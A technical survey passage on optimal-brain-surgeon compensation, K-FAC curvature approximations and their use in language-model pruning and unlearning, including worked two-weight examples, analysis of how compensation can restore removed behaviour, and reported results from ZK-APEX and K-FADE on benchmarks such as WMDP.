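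Blocks save much memory but restrict compensation. With 50 weights per block, a model with 7 billion weights needs 3.5 × 10¹¹ entries, or 1.4 terabytes. When the method deletes a weight, only the other 49 weights in the block can change to compensate, even if a weight just outside the block has an almost identical input.

### Two small matrices for each layer

K-FAC keeps links between all the weights in a matrix by storing them in compressed form. For one token, let a be the list of inputs to the matrix and g the gradient of the loss with respect to its outputs. The gradient with respect to the weight W_ij is then g_i a_j, so the Fisher entry that links W_ij with W_kl is the average of g_i g_k a_j a_l. K-FAC replaces the average of this product with a product of two averages:

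average(g_i g_k a_j a_l) ≈ average(g_i g_k) × average(a_j a_l) = G_ik A_jl.

It only has to store G, which covers the outputs, and A, which covers the inputs. Inverting these two matrices separately gives the inverse of the whole approximation. Deleting W_ij then changes every other weight W_kl in the matrix by

−W_ij × [G⁻¹]_ki [A⁻¹]_lj / ([G⁻¹]_ii [A⁻¹]_jj).

A is the layer-wise Hessian up to a constant factor. Replacing G with the identity matrix recovers the layer-wise method, which adjusts only weights in the same row as the removed weight. With G included, a weight in one row can compensate for a weight in another if the loss depends jointly on the two rows' outputs.

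For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, the approximations compare as follows.

| What the method stores | Entries | Memory at four bytes each | Links it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The matrix's full Hessian | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 1.1 petabytes | Between layers |
| Fisher blocks of 50 weights | 8.4 × 10⁸ | 3.4 gigabytes | Between blocks |
| K-FAC's G and A | 3.4 × 10⁷ | 134 megabytes | Between layers |
| The layer-wise H | 1.7 × 10⁷ | 67 megabytes | Between rows and between layers |

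K-FAC's shortcut is accurate only if the size of the gradients is unrelated to the inputs. Suppose an input a and the gradient g at an output are both 1 on the same 1% of tokens and 0 on all others. The true average of g²a² is then 0.01, but K-FAC estimates it as 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, which is a hundred times too small. A weight that serves one rare behaviour could therefore look much safer to delete than it is. Singh and Alistarh report that WoodFisher can beat K-FAC even on fully connected networks, the type for which K-FAC works most naturally.

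The omitted Hessian entries that link weights in different layers also matter. A chain of two layers with one weight each has the output w₁w₂x, so halving the first weight and doubling the second leaves the output unchanged. If the network is correct when both weights are 1, then with a squared-error loss the Hessian entry linking them at that point is as large as the curvature along either one. A method that handles each layer separately treats that entry as zero, so it cannot use a later layer to compensate for a change in an earlier one.

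### What K-FAC adds in practice

*EigenDamage* (2019) uses K-FAC to make compensation largely unnecessary. It rewrites each weight matrix in terms of the eigenvectors of the two K-FAC matrices. In these new coordinates, the weights are nearly independent, so deleting one requires little adjustment of the others. In the two-weight example, the corresponding coordinates are the sum of the weights, with a curvature of 1.8, and their difference, with a curvature of 0.2 (both measured along directions of unit length). Deleting such a coordinate changes many of the original weights slightly and need not set any of them to zero.

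*The LLM Surgeon* keeps the original coordinates and applies K-FAC with compensation to models of up to 13 billion weights. It can delete single weights, but its main experiments delete whole rows and columns. The cost of deleting row r, whose weights are w_r, is

½ w_rᵀAw_r / [G⁻¹]_rr.

The numerator measures how large that row's output usually is. Dividing by [G⁻¹]_rr adjusts for how much the loss depends on that output and how well other outputs can replace it. The method deletes the rows and columns across the whole model whose removal is estimated to increase the loss least, calculates one joint update for those that remain in each matrix, and then estimates the curvature again. It repeats this up to 40 times to keep each step small.

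The paper's comparison includes K-OBD, which also uses K-FAC and repeated steps but never adjusts the remaining weights. The figures below are perplexities for Llama-2-7B, which scores 5.12 before pruning.

| Weights removed | K-OBD, no compensation | Compensation for each row or column separately | Joint compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.48 | 5.43 | 5.25 |
| 20% | 9.14 | 7.29 | 6.18 |
| 30% | 15.43 | 10.85 | 7.83 |
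| 40% | 28.03 | 16.67 | 10.39 |
| 50% | 46.64 | 25.62 | 15.38 |

This is some of the best evidence that compensation itself works at this scale, and it also supports adjusting for all the deletions together. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the methods do not delete the same weights. K-OBD scores rows and columns using only the diagonal of the curvature, and each method chooses its later deletions from a model already changed by its earlier ones. The benefit also depends on the model. With 30% removed, OPT-6.7B had a perplexity of 11.6 with joint compensation and 13.0 without it, compared with 10.9 for the full model.

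The gain over SparseGPT is smaller. When both methods removed half the individual weights of Llama-2-7B, *The LLM Surgeon* reached a perplexity of 6.08 and SparseGPT 6.51. The newer method also re-estimated the curvature several times, while SparseGPT made a single pass, so its use of gradients may not explain the whole difference.

Perplexity makes the results look better than they are. The abstract calls the loss from removing 20% to 30% of the rows and columns negligible, but in the paper's own tests, the average score on ten other tasks fell from 71% to 67% with 20% removed and to 58% with 30% removed. With half removed, the compensated model still had a much lower word-level perplexity on Wikipedia text than K-OBD's model (44 against 136), but its average task score was no longer better (44.1% against 44.6%).

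These results also depended on the calibration data, which was Wikipedia text. After removing 30% of the rows and columns, word-level perplexity on Wikipedia was 16.9 with that data and 25.2 with general web text. Compensation best preserves performance on the kind of text used to estimate the curvature, so the choice of retain set is especially important when the goal is to remove a behaviour.

### Separating the choice from the compensation

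More recent methods still use the OBS update. Thanos (2025) deletes weights in blocks and calculates the update for several weights jointly. OBS-Diff (2025) applies the method to models that generate images in a series of steps, and counts the earlier steps more heavily in the Hessian.

Behera and colleagues choose which neurons to delete without using any data. They argue that when the same calibration text both selects the neurons and sets the compensation, the selection favours neurons that happen to be active on that text. Their method, SARATHI, approximates the absolute values of each weight matrix with a simpler matrix of rank 16. It removes the neurons that this matrix approximates well, on the theory that they are redundant. It uses data only after this step, when it calculates an OBS update from 128 text samples.

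SARATHI's results are mixed compared with those of SoBP, a method that uses calibration data for both steps. With 30% of the neurons removed from Llama-2-13B, SARATHI had lower perplexity (5.85 compared with 6.27) but also lower accuracy on common-sense tasks (62.6% compared with 66.8%). On OPT-6.7B, SoBP had clearly better perplexity and SARATHI had very slightly higher accuracy. It is hard to tell how much the OBS update contributed, because the paper's formal statement of the problem allows changes only to the deleted rows, while its text describes updating the remaining ones. On OPT-2.7B with 40% removed, a separate correction for the shift in each layer's average output reduced perplexity from 2,082 to 19.

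If selecting weights and compensating for their removal can use different information, someone removing a behaviour could select the weights with the target set and calculate the update from the retain set. SARATHI was not designed for this, but it shows that the OBS update can be applied to weights selected by another rule.

*Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations* (August 2026) raises the question of whether the OBS update is worth computing. It tested several methods, including a layer-wise version of OBS, on 24 recurrent networks, each with about 260,000 connections and trained on one of eight cognitive tasks, such as holding a stimulus in memory over a delay. The main alternative to OBS, noise-prune, keeps each connection with probability p, estimated from the connection's strength and from how the two neurons it joins fluctuate together.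 It then multiplies each remaining connection by 1/p, so that every weight keeps its original value on average.

Averaged over deletions of 10% to 80%, noise-prune preserved 86% of the networks' original accuracy, OBS about 80% and deletion by size about 69%. OBS and noise-prune performed about equally well until about half the connections were deleted. An even simpler rule, which set p from the size of each weight alone and then rescaled in the same way, did almost as well as noise-prune. A cruder form of rescaling, which followed deletion by size and multiplied all the remaining weights by the same factor to make up for the share removed, preserved only 8% of the original accuracy, far less than leaving those weights unchanged.

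The comparison put OBS at a disadvantage because it used the single-pass shortcut that did so badly on BERT. In a recurrent network, errors can also build up over time, which a layer-wise calculation doesn't account for. Any test of second-order compensation should still include a per-weight rescaling rule that takes little compute as a baseline, since beating plain deletion does not show that the inverse Hessian was needed.

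## How does a compression rule become a rule for removing a behaviour?

Compression deletes the weights that matter least. To remove a behaviour, one can instead use the target set to find and delete the weights that matter most to that behaviour, then use the retain set to adjust the remaining weights.

Maheri, Cotterill and colleagues (2025), in *ZK-APEX*, turned OBS around in this way. They consider a company that has to remove some training data from a model after customers have adapted their copies to their own data. The company scores each weight by how much its deletion would raise the loss on the forget set:

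S_i = −g_i w_i + ½h_i w_i²,

where g_i and h_i are the slope and curvature of that loss along weight i. It publishes a list of the highest-scoring weights. Each customer's device sets them to zero and computes the OBS update for the whole group, with curvature measured on the customer's own data. The score has the same curvature term as OBD's saliency but keeps the slope, since a model trained on many things need not be at a minimum of the loss on the forget set alone.

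This division of labour protects privacy, because neither side has to share its data with the other. But the two data sets would have to stay separate even if one person held both.

### Why the target examples stay out of the Hessian

Including target examples in the Hessian would make compensation preserve the behaviour being removed. For example, suppose the linear unit y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has both weights at 1, and its two inputs are uncorrelated in the retain set. The target input is (1, 1), which gives an output of 2. Deleting the first weight leaves the second unchanged and reduces that output to 1.

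If we now mix in as many copies of the target input as there are retain examples, the average of x₁x₂ over the mixture is 0.5, so compensation raises the second weight to 1.5. The target output goes back up to 1.5, which undoes half of the removal. The loss on the retain set also rises by 0.625 instead of 0.5.

*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar practical problem with K-FADE, a method that uses curvature to make a model forget but doesn't delete weights. Including the forget set in the curvature calculation generally made the updates do more damage elsewhere, so K-FADE uses the retain set alone.

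Ordinary chat logs probably contain many replies that give in to a user's false claim. Correcting those replies would not keep sycophancy out of a layer-wise method's Hessian, which depends only on the layer's inputs. The prompts with false claims would still contribute to it, so they must be removed as well.

### The general rule

OBS requires one weight to change by −w_q, but the same method can require any chosen quantity to change by an amount c. If a is the gradient of that quantity with respect to the weights, a small edit δ changes the quantity by about aᵀδ. The best edit then minimises ½δᵀHδ subject to aᵀδ = c, with H measured on the retain set.

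The derivation follows the one for OBS, with a in place of e_q. Setting the derivatives of ½δᵀHδ − λ(aᵀδ − c) to zero gives Hδ = λa, so δ = λH⁻¹a. The constraint fixes λ = c/(aᵀH⁻¹a), and therefore

δ = cH⁻¹a / (aᵀH⁻¹a), at a cost of c² / (2aᵀH⁻¹a).

Among all edits x that change the quantity by c, δ minimises ½xᵀHx. Any other such edit has the form δ + v, where aᵀv = 0 because both edits change the quantity by the same amount. Substituting δ + v for x gives ½δᵀHδ + vᵀHδ + ½vᵀHv. The middle term equals λvᵀa, which is zero, and the last term cannot be negative.

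No way of changing the same weights, including fine-tuning, can go below this minimum, as long as the quadratic approximation holds and the quantity changes by aᵀδ. Large models also need an approximate H, such as K-FAC or a layer-wise matrix. The rule then finds the edit with the smallest loss increase as estimated with that matrix, but a different edit may have a smaller increase under the full Hessian.

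Different choices of a give methods that otherwise look unrelated.

| What has to change | a | c | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value of weight q | e_q | −w_q | The OBS update and saliency |
| The loss on the target set | The gradient of that loss | The rise wanted | A Gauss-Newton unlearning step |
| A layer's output on one input | That input | The change wanted in the output | A one-fact edit |

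One edit can also meet several requirements at once. If each column of A is the vector a for one requirement, and c lists the corresponding desired changes, the update is δ = H⁻¹A(AᵀH⁻¹A)⁻¹c. Maheri and colleagues' update for a group of deleted weights has this form.

McKinney and colleagues approach the unlearning step from the other side. They fix the damage and look for the edit that raises the target loss most. If g is the gradient of the target loss and δᵀHδ may not exceed ε², the best edit is

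δ = εH⁻¹g / √(gᵀH⁻¹g),

which points in the same direction as the general rule. K-FADE scales its steps in this way, so each does roughly the same amount of damage. Since g describes the slope only at the current weights, the method recalculates both the gradient and the curvature before each step. A step of this kind usually changes many weights slightly and sets none of them to zero.

K-FADE measures damage by how far the model's new probabilities are from its old ones, using the KL divergence. This divergence is zero before the edit and cannot be negative, so its slope there is zero even if training stopped early. *CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) also gets a zero slope in model editing by using a Bregman divergence, which subtracts the slope term from the change in loss. Both choices lead to the Gauss-Newton matrix, and neither needs OBS's assumption that training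 has reached a minimum.

In the sycophancy example, raising the loss on sycophantic replies makes them less likely but doesn't determine what replaces them. It might be better to increase the log-probability of the correct answer C minus that of the user's suggestion B. Then a would be the gradient of this difference, and c would be the amount by which it has to increase.

For a one-fact edit, a is the list of activations that a layer receives when the prompt mentions the subject. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues illustrate their method, ROME, by editing a model to place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle. They estimate the equivalent of H from Wikipedia text. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) proves that, of all updates to the layer that produce the new output, ROME's adds the least variance to the layer's output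 on ordinary inputs, if those inputs are normally distributed. This is the earlier minimisation result applied to a single layer.

### The two-weight example with a target

In the earlier example, both weights are 1 and the average of x₁x₂ over the retain set is 0.8. This average arises, for instance, when 90% of the inputs are (1, 1) or its negative and the other 10% are (1, −1) or its negative. Suppose the target is the input (1, 0), on which the output should fall from 1 to 0. The output there is w₁, so this requirement is the same as deleting the first weight. The edit that does this while changing outputs on the retain set least is the OBS update, which changes the weights from (1, 1) to (0, 1.8).

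| Input | Share of retain set, with its negative | Original output | After deletion alone | After compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the target | None | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 90% | 2 | 1 | 1.8 |
| (1, −1) | 10% | 0 | −1 | −1.8 |
| (0, 1) | None | 1 | 1 | 1.8 |

The removal succeeds, and the average retain loss rises by only 0.18, as before. But on (1, −1), compensation more than triples the rise, from 0.5 to 1.62. Such inputs make up a tenth of the retain set, so they add only 0.16 to the average. If they made up a hundredth, compensation would push their output even further off, to −1.98, but the average loss would rise by just 0.02, and the removal would look almost perfect to someone checking only the average.

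Deleting the weight leaves the output for the input (0, 1) at 1, but compensation then raises it to 1.8. Compensation can therefore damage behaviour that never depended on the deleted weight.

CrispEdit would make a slightly different edit here, because it discards the directions in which the retain loss curves most and edits only along the flat ones. The flat direction raises one weight and lowers the other by the same amount, so the edited weights are (0, 2). This keeps the output on (1, 1) at exactly 2 but moves the output on (1, −1) to −2. The retain loss rises by 0.20, slightly more than the minimum of 0.18.

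### When compensation brings the target back

On (1, 1), compensation restores the output from 1 to 1.8. This helps if the input comes from behaviour we want to keep. But if a target prompt also produces (1, 1) at this layer, compensation undoes 80% of the removal, even if the Hessian includes no target examples. Separating the data sets does not help when the model represents the two kinds of prompt in the same way.

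Maheri and colleagues break the change in forget-set loss into parts that show how this happens. If the target is (1, 1) and the behaviour to be removed is an output of 2, deletion alone raises the target loss by 0.5. Adjusting the second weight would by itself add 0.32. The cross term, which depends on the curvature linking the deleted weight to the surviving one, subtracts 0.8. The total rise is 0.02, so almost none of the forgetting remains.

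The method's proponents expect the compensating terms to stay under control in real models. Their selection step deletes the weights to which the forget-set loss is most sensitive, and damping limits the size of the adjustments. They also argue that the forget-set Hessian has only weak links between different modules of the network, such as layers. That argument doesn't cover the links inside each module, where a block-wise update makes its adjustments. Anyone using the method should therefore measure the target behaviour before and after compensation.

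One remedy is to add a second requirement. In the example, requiring both w₁ = 0 and an output of zero on (1, 1) forces both weights to zero. The retain loss then rises by 1.8, ten times as much as before, because most of the retain set is also (1, 1).

### A measure of entanglement

The general rule quantifies this conflict. Shifting the output on an input x by 1 corresponds to a = x and c = 1, so the minimum increase in loss is 1/(2xᵀH⁻¹x).

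| Input whose output shifts by 1 | xᵀH⁻¹x | Minimum rise in retain loss |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 10 | 0.05 |
| (1, 0) | 2.78 | 0.18 |
| (1, 1) | 1.11 | 0.45 |

The least damaging edit for (1, −1) raises the first weight and lowers the second by 0.5 each, which leaves the output on (1, 1) unchanged. The least damaging edit for (1, 1) raises both weights by 0.5. Both edits move the same two weights by the same distance, but one does nine times as much damage as the other. Two behaviours can therefore share all their weights and still be easy to separate if they depend on different directions.

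Entanglement can be defined as the least damage to the retain set that a given change in the target requires, c²/(2aᵀH⁻¹a). To compare two targets fairly, c has to represent a similar change in behaviour for both, such as the same fall in the probability of a sycophantic answer.

The definition also determines how much removal a fixed tolerance allows. If the retain loss may rise by at most B, the target can change by at most √(2B × aᵀH⁻¹a). With B = 0.05, the output can shift by 1 on (1, −1) but only by a third on (1, 1). *Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (2025) sets up unlearning with a limit of this kind, which the user chooses in advance. It also warns that when the forget and retain sets overlap in their statistics or meaning, optimising aggressively on one can severely damage performance on the other.

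*GUARD* (2025) instead measures the conflict by the inner product of the average gradients on the forget and retain sets. It gives less weight to the forget examples whose gradients align most with the retain gradient. In the two-weight example, the original outputs are all correct, so the retain gradient is zero. The inner product would therefore be zero for all three inputs, despite the ninefold difference in their quadratic cost. Away from a minimum, though, the inner product includes a first-order effect that the quadratic cost omits.

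A small predicted increase in retain loss can mean either that the target is easy to separate or that the retain set lacks relevant examples. If the retain set had no examples of (1, −1) or its negative, the predicted increase from shifting the output there would be zero. Damping would add a small penalty, but that penalty contains no information about the missing behaviour.

The same could happen with sycophancy if resisting false claims and resisting good corrections depend on similar directions. Adding examples of good corrections to the retain set would then raise the predicted increase in retain loss from the removal. Without them, the prediction would be misleadingly small, and the edit could make the model less open to correction without any rise in the measured retain loss. Computing the predicted increase both with and without these examples would directly test for entanglement.

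### What the retain set protects

Ikram and colleagues call their retain data a proxy for the capabilities they want to preserve. Compression studies offer the most evidence on how good such proxies are, because many of them test the same method with different calibration data, though none of them removes a behaviour.

In a layer-wise method, the Hessian is a sum over examples, so each kind of text affects it in proportion to its share of the calibration data and the size of its activations. *Multilingual Brain Surgeon* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested how this affects pruning by using SparseGPT to delete half the weights of BLOOM-7b1, a multilingual model. Average perplexity across languages was 59.8 with English calibration text alone, 23.8 with 20 languages sampled in proportion to their share of the training data, and 22.6 with equal shares. Accuracy on other tasks rose only from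 55.4% with English alone to 56.1% with proportional sampling.

The effect on particular abilities can be much larger. Xu, Xing and colleagues used SparseGPT to remove 60% of the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, always with 128 passages of calibration text (*Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, 2026). The figures below are percentages of the original model's score.

| Calibration data | General | Common sense | Code | Mathematics |
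|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 (general web text) | 60.7 | 84.4 | 0.4 | 14.5 |
| MetaMath (mathematics problems) | 46.2 | 81.8 | 19.9 | 52.2 |
| Equal mix of four kinds | 59.7 | 85.3 | 52.3 | 37.8 |

The choice of calibration data made little difference on tests of common sense, but the model pruned with web text lost almost all its ability to write code. The equal mix prevented most of that loss, though it preserved mathematical ability less well than mathematics problems alone did.

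These figures probably overstate the effect of a poor retain set on behaviour removal. The differences grew as Xu and colleagues deleted more weights. When they deleted 30%, the model kept 93.3% of its overall score with web text and 97.9% with the equal mix. Maheri and colleagues delete only 4% of the weights in the layers they target.

SparseGPT also uses calibration data both to choose deletions and to compensate for them, whereas a removal method would use the retain set only to compensate. Wanda uses calibration data only to choose deletions. It scores each weight by multiplying its size by the size of its inputs, and it leaves the surviving weights unchanged. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, switching the calibration data from English to proportional sampling cut Wanda's perplexity from 64.7 to 26.3. SparseGPT improved by a similar amount, which means that much of its benefit must come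 from choosing better deletions.

Xu and colleagues found a larger difference between the methods. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best and worst of the main calibration sets differed in overall score by 18.8 points with SparseGPT and 4.4 with Wanda. On Qwen2.5-7B, replacing web text with the equal mix raised the score by 23.9 points with SparseGPT and 13.9 with Wanda. They suggest that compensation makes SparseGPT more sensitive to its data, but they note that the gap does not prove this, and the two methods also choose different weights.

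Another option is to weight the retain examples. *Compressing Language Models for Specialized Domains* (Williams, Chrysostomou and colleagues, 2025) starts from a weighted sum of two Hessians, one from specialist text and one from general text. Its own method, MixCal, adds the activations from both kinds of text together before computing H. With half its weights deleted, Llama-3.1-8B kept 88.6% of its accuracy on legal tasks with MixCal, compared with 72.9% when SparseGPT used general text. General accuracy was almost the same, at 92.6% and 92.2%. Averaged over several models, including legal text lowered perplexity on legal documents as much as MixCal did, so for that measure the choice of data seems to matter more than the way of combining it.

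Weighting the inputs cannot remove entanglement. If (1, −1) counted as much as (1, 1) in the two-weight example, the average of x₁x₂ would be zero and the second weight would not change. Compensation would then stop making the rare input worse, but it would not help the common one either.

Calibration examples of the right general kind may still fail to protect a specific ability. Kurz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Language-Specific Calibration for Pruning Multilingual Large Language Models*, deleted half the weights of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with SparseGPT. Perplexity on Arabic text was 17.2 with Arabic calibration data and 34.4 with English data. But the model's score on Arabic factual questions fell from 8.9 to 3.5 even with Arabic data, and its score on English questions fell from 38.3 to 20.2 with English data. General text in a language seems to protect fluency better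 than factual recall in that language.

A retain set for sycophancy would therefore need separate examples of skills such as coding and factual recall, as well as ordinary conversation and the matched true claims described earlier. K-FADE's data for a cybersecurity removal similarly combined 4,000 Wikipedia passages with 4,000 from a retain set made for that subject.

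## What happened when second-order updates were used to make models forget?

Two papers come closest to testing the idea. Maheri and colleagues delete weights and adjust the remaining ones to compensate, as OBS does, but they remove training data rather than a behaviour. McKinney and colleagues use the same mathematics without deleting any weights, so their results show how much damage a good curvature estimate can prevent but don't test compensation.

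### Deleting training data from a personalised model

ZK-APEX, a method from Maheri and colleagues, starts from a model that a customer has already adapted. For the vision test, they took ViT-B/16, a Google image classifier trained on the photographs in ImageNet, and fine-tuned it on ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of drawings. The forget set was a random sample of 33,600 of the original training images (2.6%). For the language test, they trained OPT-125M, a small Meta model, on code in Scala, C, C++ and Java, and then personalised it on Rust. The forget set was 4.8% of the Scala examples.

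The company never sees the customer's copy, so it computes the deletion scores described earlier from the original model. Maheri and colleagues argue that the ranking still holds for the customer's copy if personalisation changes the weights only slightly, as it does with methods that train small add-on modules. Their main vision experiment fine-tuned the whole model, so this argument may not apply to it. They deleted 4% of the weights in the vision model's feed-forward layers. For OPT-125M, the paper's text also gives 4%, but its results table gives 2%.

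Each customer's device compensates using the group formula from earlier, with a damped empirical Fisher matrix that it estimates in blocks from about 1,000 of the customer's examples.

The customer's device then produces a zero-knowledge proof. This cryptographic certificate lets the company check the deletions and the equations behind the OBS update without seeing the model or the personal data. It shows that the device carried out the procedure, but it does not show that the model has forgotten anything.

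### What compensation added

The table gives accuracy in percent. "Retrained" means that Maheri and colleagues trained the model again without the forget set, then personalised it again. AdaptFormer is a personalisation method that freezes the original weights and trains small added modules.

| Model and test data | Before | Deletion alone | With compensation | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, fully fine-tuned: forget set | 89.5 | 50.2 | 50.2 | 50.1 |
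| ViT, fully fine-tuned: personal data | 81.0 | 74.3 | 80.9 | 81.0 |
| ViT with AdaptFormer: forget set | 92.5 | 54.8 | 54.7 | 54.7 |
| ViT with AdaptFormer: personal data | 82.5 | 77.9 | 81.4 | 82.3 |
| OPT-125M: forget set | 65.3 | 61.9 | 61.8 | 61.5 |
| OPT-125M: personal data | 77.4 | 71.6 | 75.6 | 77.3 |

The two middle columns use the same deletions, so the difference between them is the effect of compensation. The OBS experiments of the 1990s lacked this comparison. On the fully fine-tuned vision model, deletion lowered personal accuracy by 6.7 points and compensation restored 6.6 of them, about 99%. (The paper's text gives the drop from deletion as 3.4%, which doesn't match its table.) With AdaptFormer, compensation restored 3.5 of the 4.6 points lost. On OPT-125M, it restored 4.0 of 5.8 points, about 70%. It reversed a larger share of the damage to perplexity, which rose from 3.16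 to 3.44 with deletion alone but only to 3.20 with compensation.

That is good evidence that compensation preserves performance on the kind of data used to compute it. Maheri and colleagues measured retention only on the customer's kind of data, so their results don't show whether the rest of the model's behaviour was preserved. In the two-weight example, compensation made the output worse on inputs that were rare or missing in the curvature data, and an experiment without a third test set for such inputs can't detect that.

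The vision model's forgetting figures are also puzzling. A classifier that has never seen a random 2.6% of ImageNet should recognise those photographs about as well as any other new ones. Yet accuracy on them fell to 50.1% even after retraining. The original model can't have relied much on having memorised them, either. Maheri and colleagues ran a membership test, which uses the model's losses to infer whether an image was in its training data. The test scored 54.0 before any unlearning, where 50 is chance, so the model must have handled unseen photographs almost as well as the forget set. After deletion and compensation it scored 50.2, which suggests that the model had become equally bad at both. Taken literally, these results mean that removing one image in forty, by deletion or by retraining, greatly reduced the model's general ability to recognise photographs. This is hard to believe,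 and the paper doesn't explain it. The comparison between deletion with and without compensation is therefore more informative than the size of the drop.

The other baselines are weak. One epoch of gradient ascent left personal accuracy at 72.6%, and one epoch of SCRUB, which alternates between raising the loss on the forget set and lowering it on the retain set, left it at 79.6%. Maheri and colleagues stopped both after one epoch because proving longer training cryptographically would take too much computation. Someone who doesn't need the proof could fine-tune the damaged model on the personal data for a while. The paper tests neither this nor the per-weight rescaling that did well in recurrent networks and takes little computation, so it doesn't show that the inverse Fisher matrix was necessary.

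### Did the target come back?

In these tests, compensation restored hardly any of what deletion had removed. Accuracy on the forget set was the same with and without compensation, to within 0.1 points. Perplexity, a finer measure, rose from 6.89 to 10.85 on OPT-125M's forget set with deletion alone, and compensation lowered it to 10.62, reversing about 6% of the rise. For unlearning this was arguably an improvement, because the retrained model's perplexity was 10.53. For a behaviour like sycophancy, where there is no retrained model to match, the same shift would mean that a little of the behaviour had returned.

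Maheri and colleagues also offer a proof that compensation can't undo much of the forgetting. Let g be the slope of the forget-set loss along the surviving weights, Q the curvature of that loss along them, and K the curvature that links them to the deleted weights. If w_M lists the original values of the deleted weights and b = g − Kw_M, the most that any adjustment of the survivors can take back is

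½bᵀQ⁻¹b.

The bound is correct for a quadratic loss, but it can be large enough to let compensation reverse all of the forgetting. In the two-weight example with target input (1, 1), the slope is zero and both K and Q are 1, so the bound is 0.5, exactly the amount that deletion added to the target loss. The OBS update reversed 0.48 of this. Whether the bound is reassuring in a real model depends on the sizes of g, K and Q, which the paper doesn't report. The proof also adds damping to Q, which tightens the calculated bound without changing the actual forget-set loss.

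The choice of data probably helped too. Drawings differ from photographs, and Rust differs from Scala, so adjustments that protect one don't necessarily restore the other. A sycophantic reply and a reply that accepts a good correction probably have much more in common. Maheri and colleagues acknowledge that balancing retention and forgetting is inherently difficult when the data to keep and the data to forget overlap, and they suggest restricting compensation to directions that don't affect the forget set. This restriction is similar to the second requirement in the earlier two-weight example, which protected the removal but raised the damage tenfold.

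They also varied the forget set. When it came from one image class or from eight, the results stayed within 0.4% of retraining. With random forget sets, forgetting roughly matched retraining until the set reached 10% of the training data, but was clearly weaker at 20%, probably because the number of deleted weights stayed fixed. These tests include no figures for deletion alone, so they don't show what compensation contributed.

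### Earlier uses of curvature in unlearning

Maheri and colleagues say they were the first to use OBS compensation in machine unlearning. No earlier case has come to light, though earlier work had used parts of the method separately. *Dissecting Language Models* (2024) selectively pruned GPT-2 Large and Llama 2 to make them less toxic, without an OBS update. In *Second-Order Information Matters* (2024), Gu, Sultana and colleagues borrowed the inverse-Fisher recursion from work on pruning but deleted no weights. Their method, Fisher Removal, multiplies the gradient on the forget set by the inverse curvature of the remaining data, estimated in blocks of 48 weights.

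Gu and colleagues' results were mixed. A small GPT-Neo model had memorised 16 of the medical transcripts they sampled. Gradient ascent reduced this to 8, Fisher Removal to 4 and retraining to none. But when they removed 256 examples of a physical common-sense test from OPT-2.7B in two rounds, its accuracy on that test fell by 12.6 points with Fisher Removal, 18.5 with gradient ascent and only 0.5 with retraining. An approximation that uses blocks of 48 weights leaves out most of the links between weights. K-FADE follows the same rule with a better approximation.

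### How K-FADE takes its steps

K-FADE raises the loss on the forget set while limiting the KL divergence between the model's original and updated outputs on the retain set. It approximates this divergence by ½δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in the weights and H is the Gauss-Newton matrix described earlier, so the limit on outputs becomes a limit on weight changes. H summarises the whole retain set, whereas ordinary fine-tuning uses only a small batch of retain examples at each step.

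Each step requires H⁻¹g, where g is the gradient of the target loss. If V is the part of g for one weight matrix, K-FAC gives the matching part of the step as G⁻¹VA⁻¹, with G and A as defined earlier. McKinney and colleagues often use EK-FAC, a refinement that keeps K-FAC's directions but remeasures the curvature along each one in a second pass over the data. This partly corrects for K-FAC's assumption that gradient size is unrelated to the inputs.

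Damping matters because H is nearly singular. Inverting H would multiply any slope along a direction with curvature 10⁻⁹ by a billion. Adding a damping constant of 10⁻⁸ reduces the multiplier to about 90 million. This is a useful precaution, since a direction may look flat only because the retain set is too small.

With the step scaling described earlier, each step has a predicted divergence of about ε²/2, so doubling ε quadruples the predicted damage. Four steps in the same direction would do sixteen times the damage of one, so keeping the steps equal in size doesn't guarantee a small total change.

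McKinney and colleagues also replaced the usual target loss, −log p, with log((1 − p)/p). The slope of −log p is very small when the model is confident. If the model gives the correct token a probability of p = 0.99, raising that token's score by one unit lowers the loss by only about 0.01, whereas log((1 − p)/p) always changes by one for each unit of score. The new loss worked better when the method needed many steps.

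### Removing hazardous knowledge

The first benchmark, WMDP, uses multiple-choice questions to measure knowledge that could help someone make weapons or attack computer systems. McKinney and colleagues applied K-FADE to Zephyr-7B-β, an open chat model, taking four steps on biology texts and four on cybersecurity texts. The steps changed only feed-forward weights in layers 3 to 6. They compared K-FADE with RMU, described earlier, and ELM, which trains the model to give harmless, fluent answers on the forbidden subjects.

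| Measure | Original | ELM | RMU | K-FADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, % correct | 64.3 | 29.8 | 30.4 | 30.1 |
| WMDP cybersecurity, % correct | 44.7 | 27.3 | 27.1 | 27.7 |
| MMLU (general knowledge), % correct | 58.4 | 56.7 | 57.5 | 57.2 |
| MT-Bench (chat quality, out of 10) | 7.2 | 6.86 | 6.71 | 6.91 |
| KL divergence per token on instructions | 0 | 0.067 | 0.053 | 0.029 |

All three methods brought the hazardous scores close to the 25% that guessing would give, and they reduced general knowledge by about the same amount. They differ most clearly in the last row, which covers 30,000 instructions from Alpaca, a collection of everyday requests. McKinney and colleagues had not used any of these instructions to estimate the curvature. K-FADE's average change was about 45% smaller than RMU's, and the confidence intervals don't overlap. This independent check, of a kind ZK-APEX lacks,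 shows that curvature estimated from Wikipedia and cybersecurity texts also protected ordinary chat.

Some outputs were damaged much more severely than the average suggests. Asked how a virus enters a host cell, the K-FADE model produced a string of brackets and the repeated fragment "Ant", with a divergence of 17.8. If one completion in a thousand changed that much, those completions alone would make up more than half of the reported average. The model also broke down when asked to compare two short DNA sequences. RMU failed in a similar way on summaries of articles about smallpox and Ebola. ELM had fewer extreme failures but changed nearly all its answers a little, and it responded to simple C programs with irrelevant remarks.

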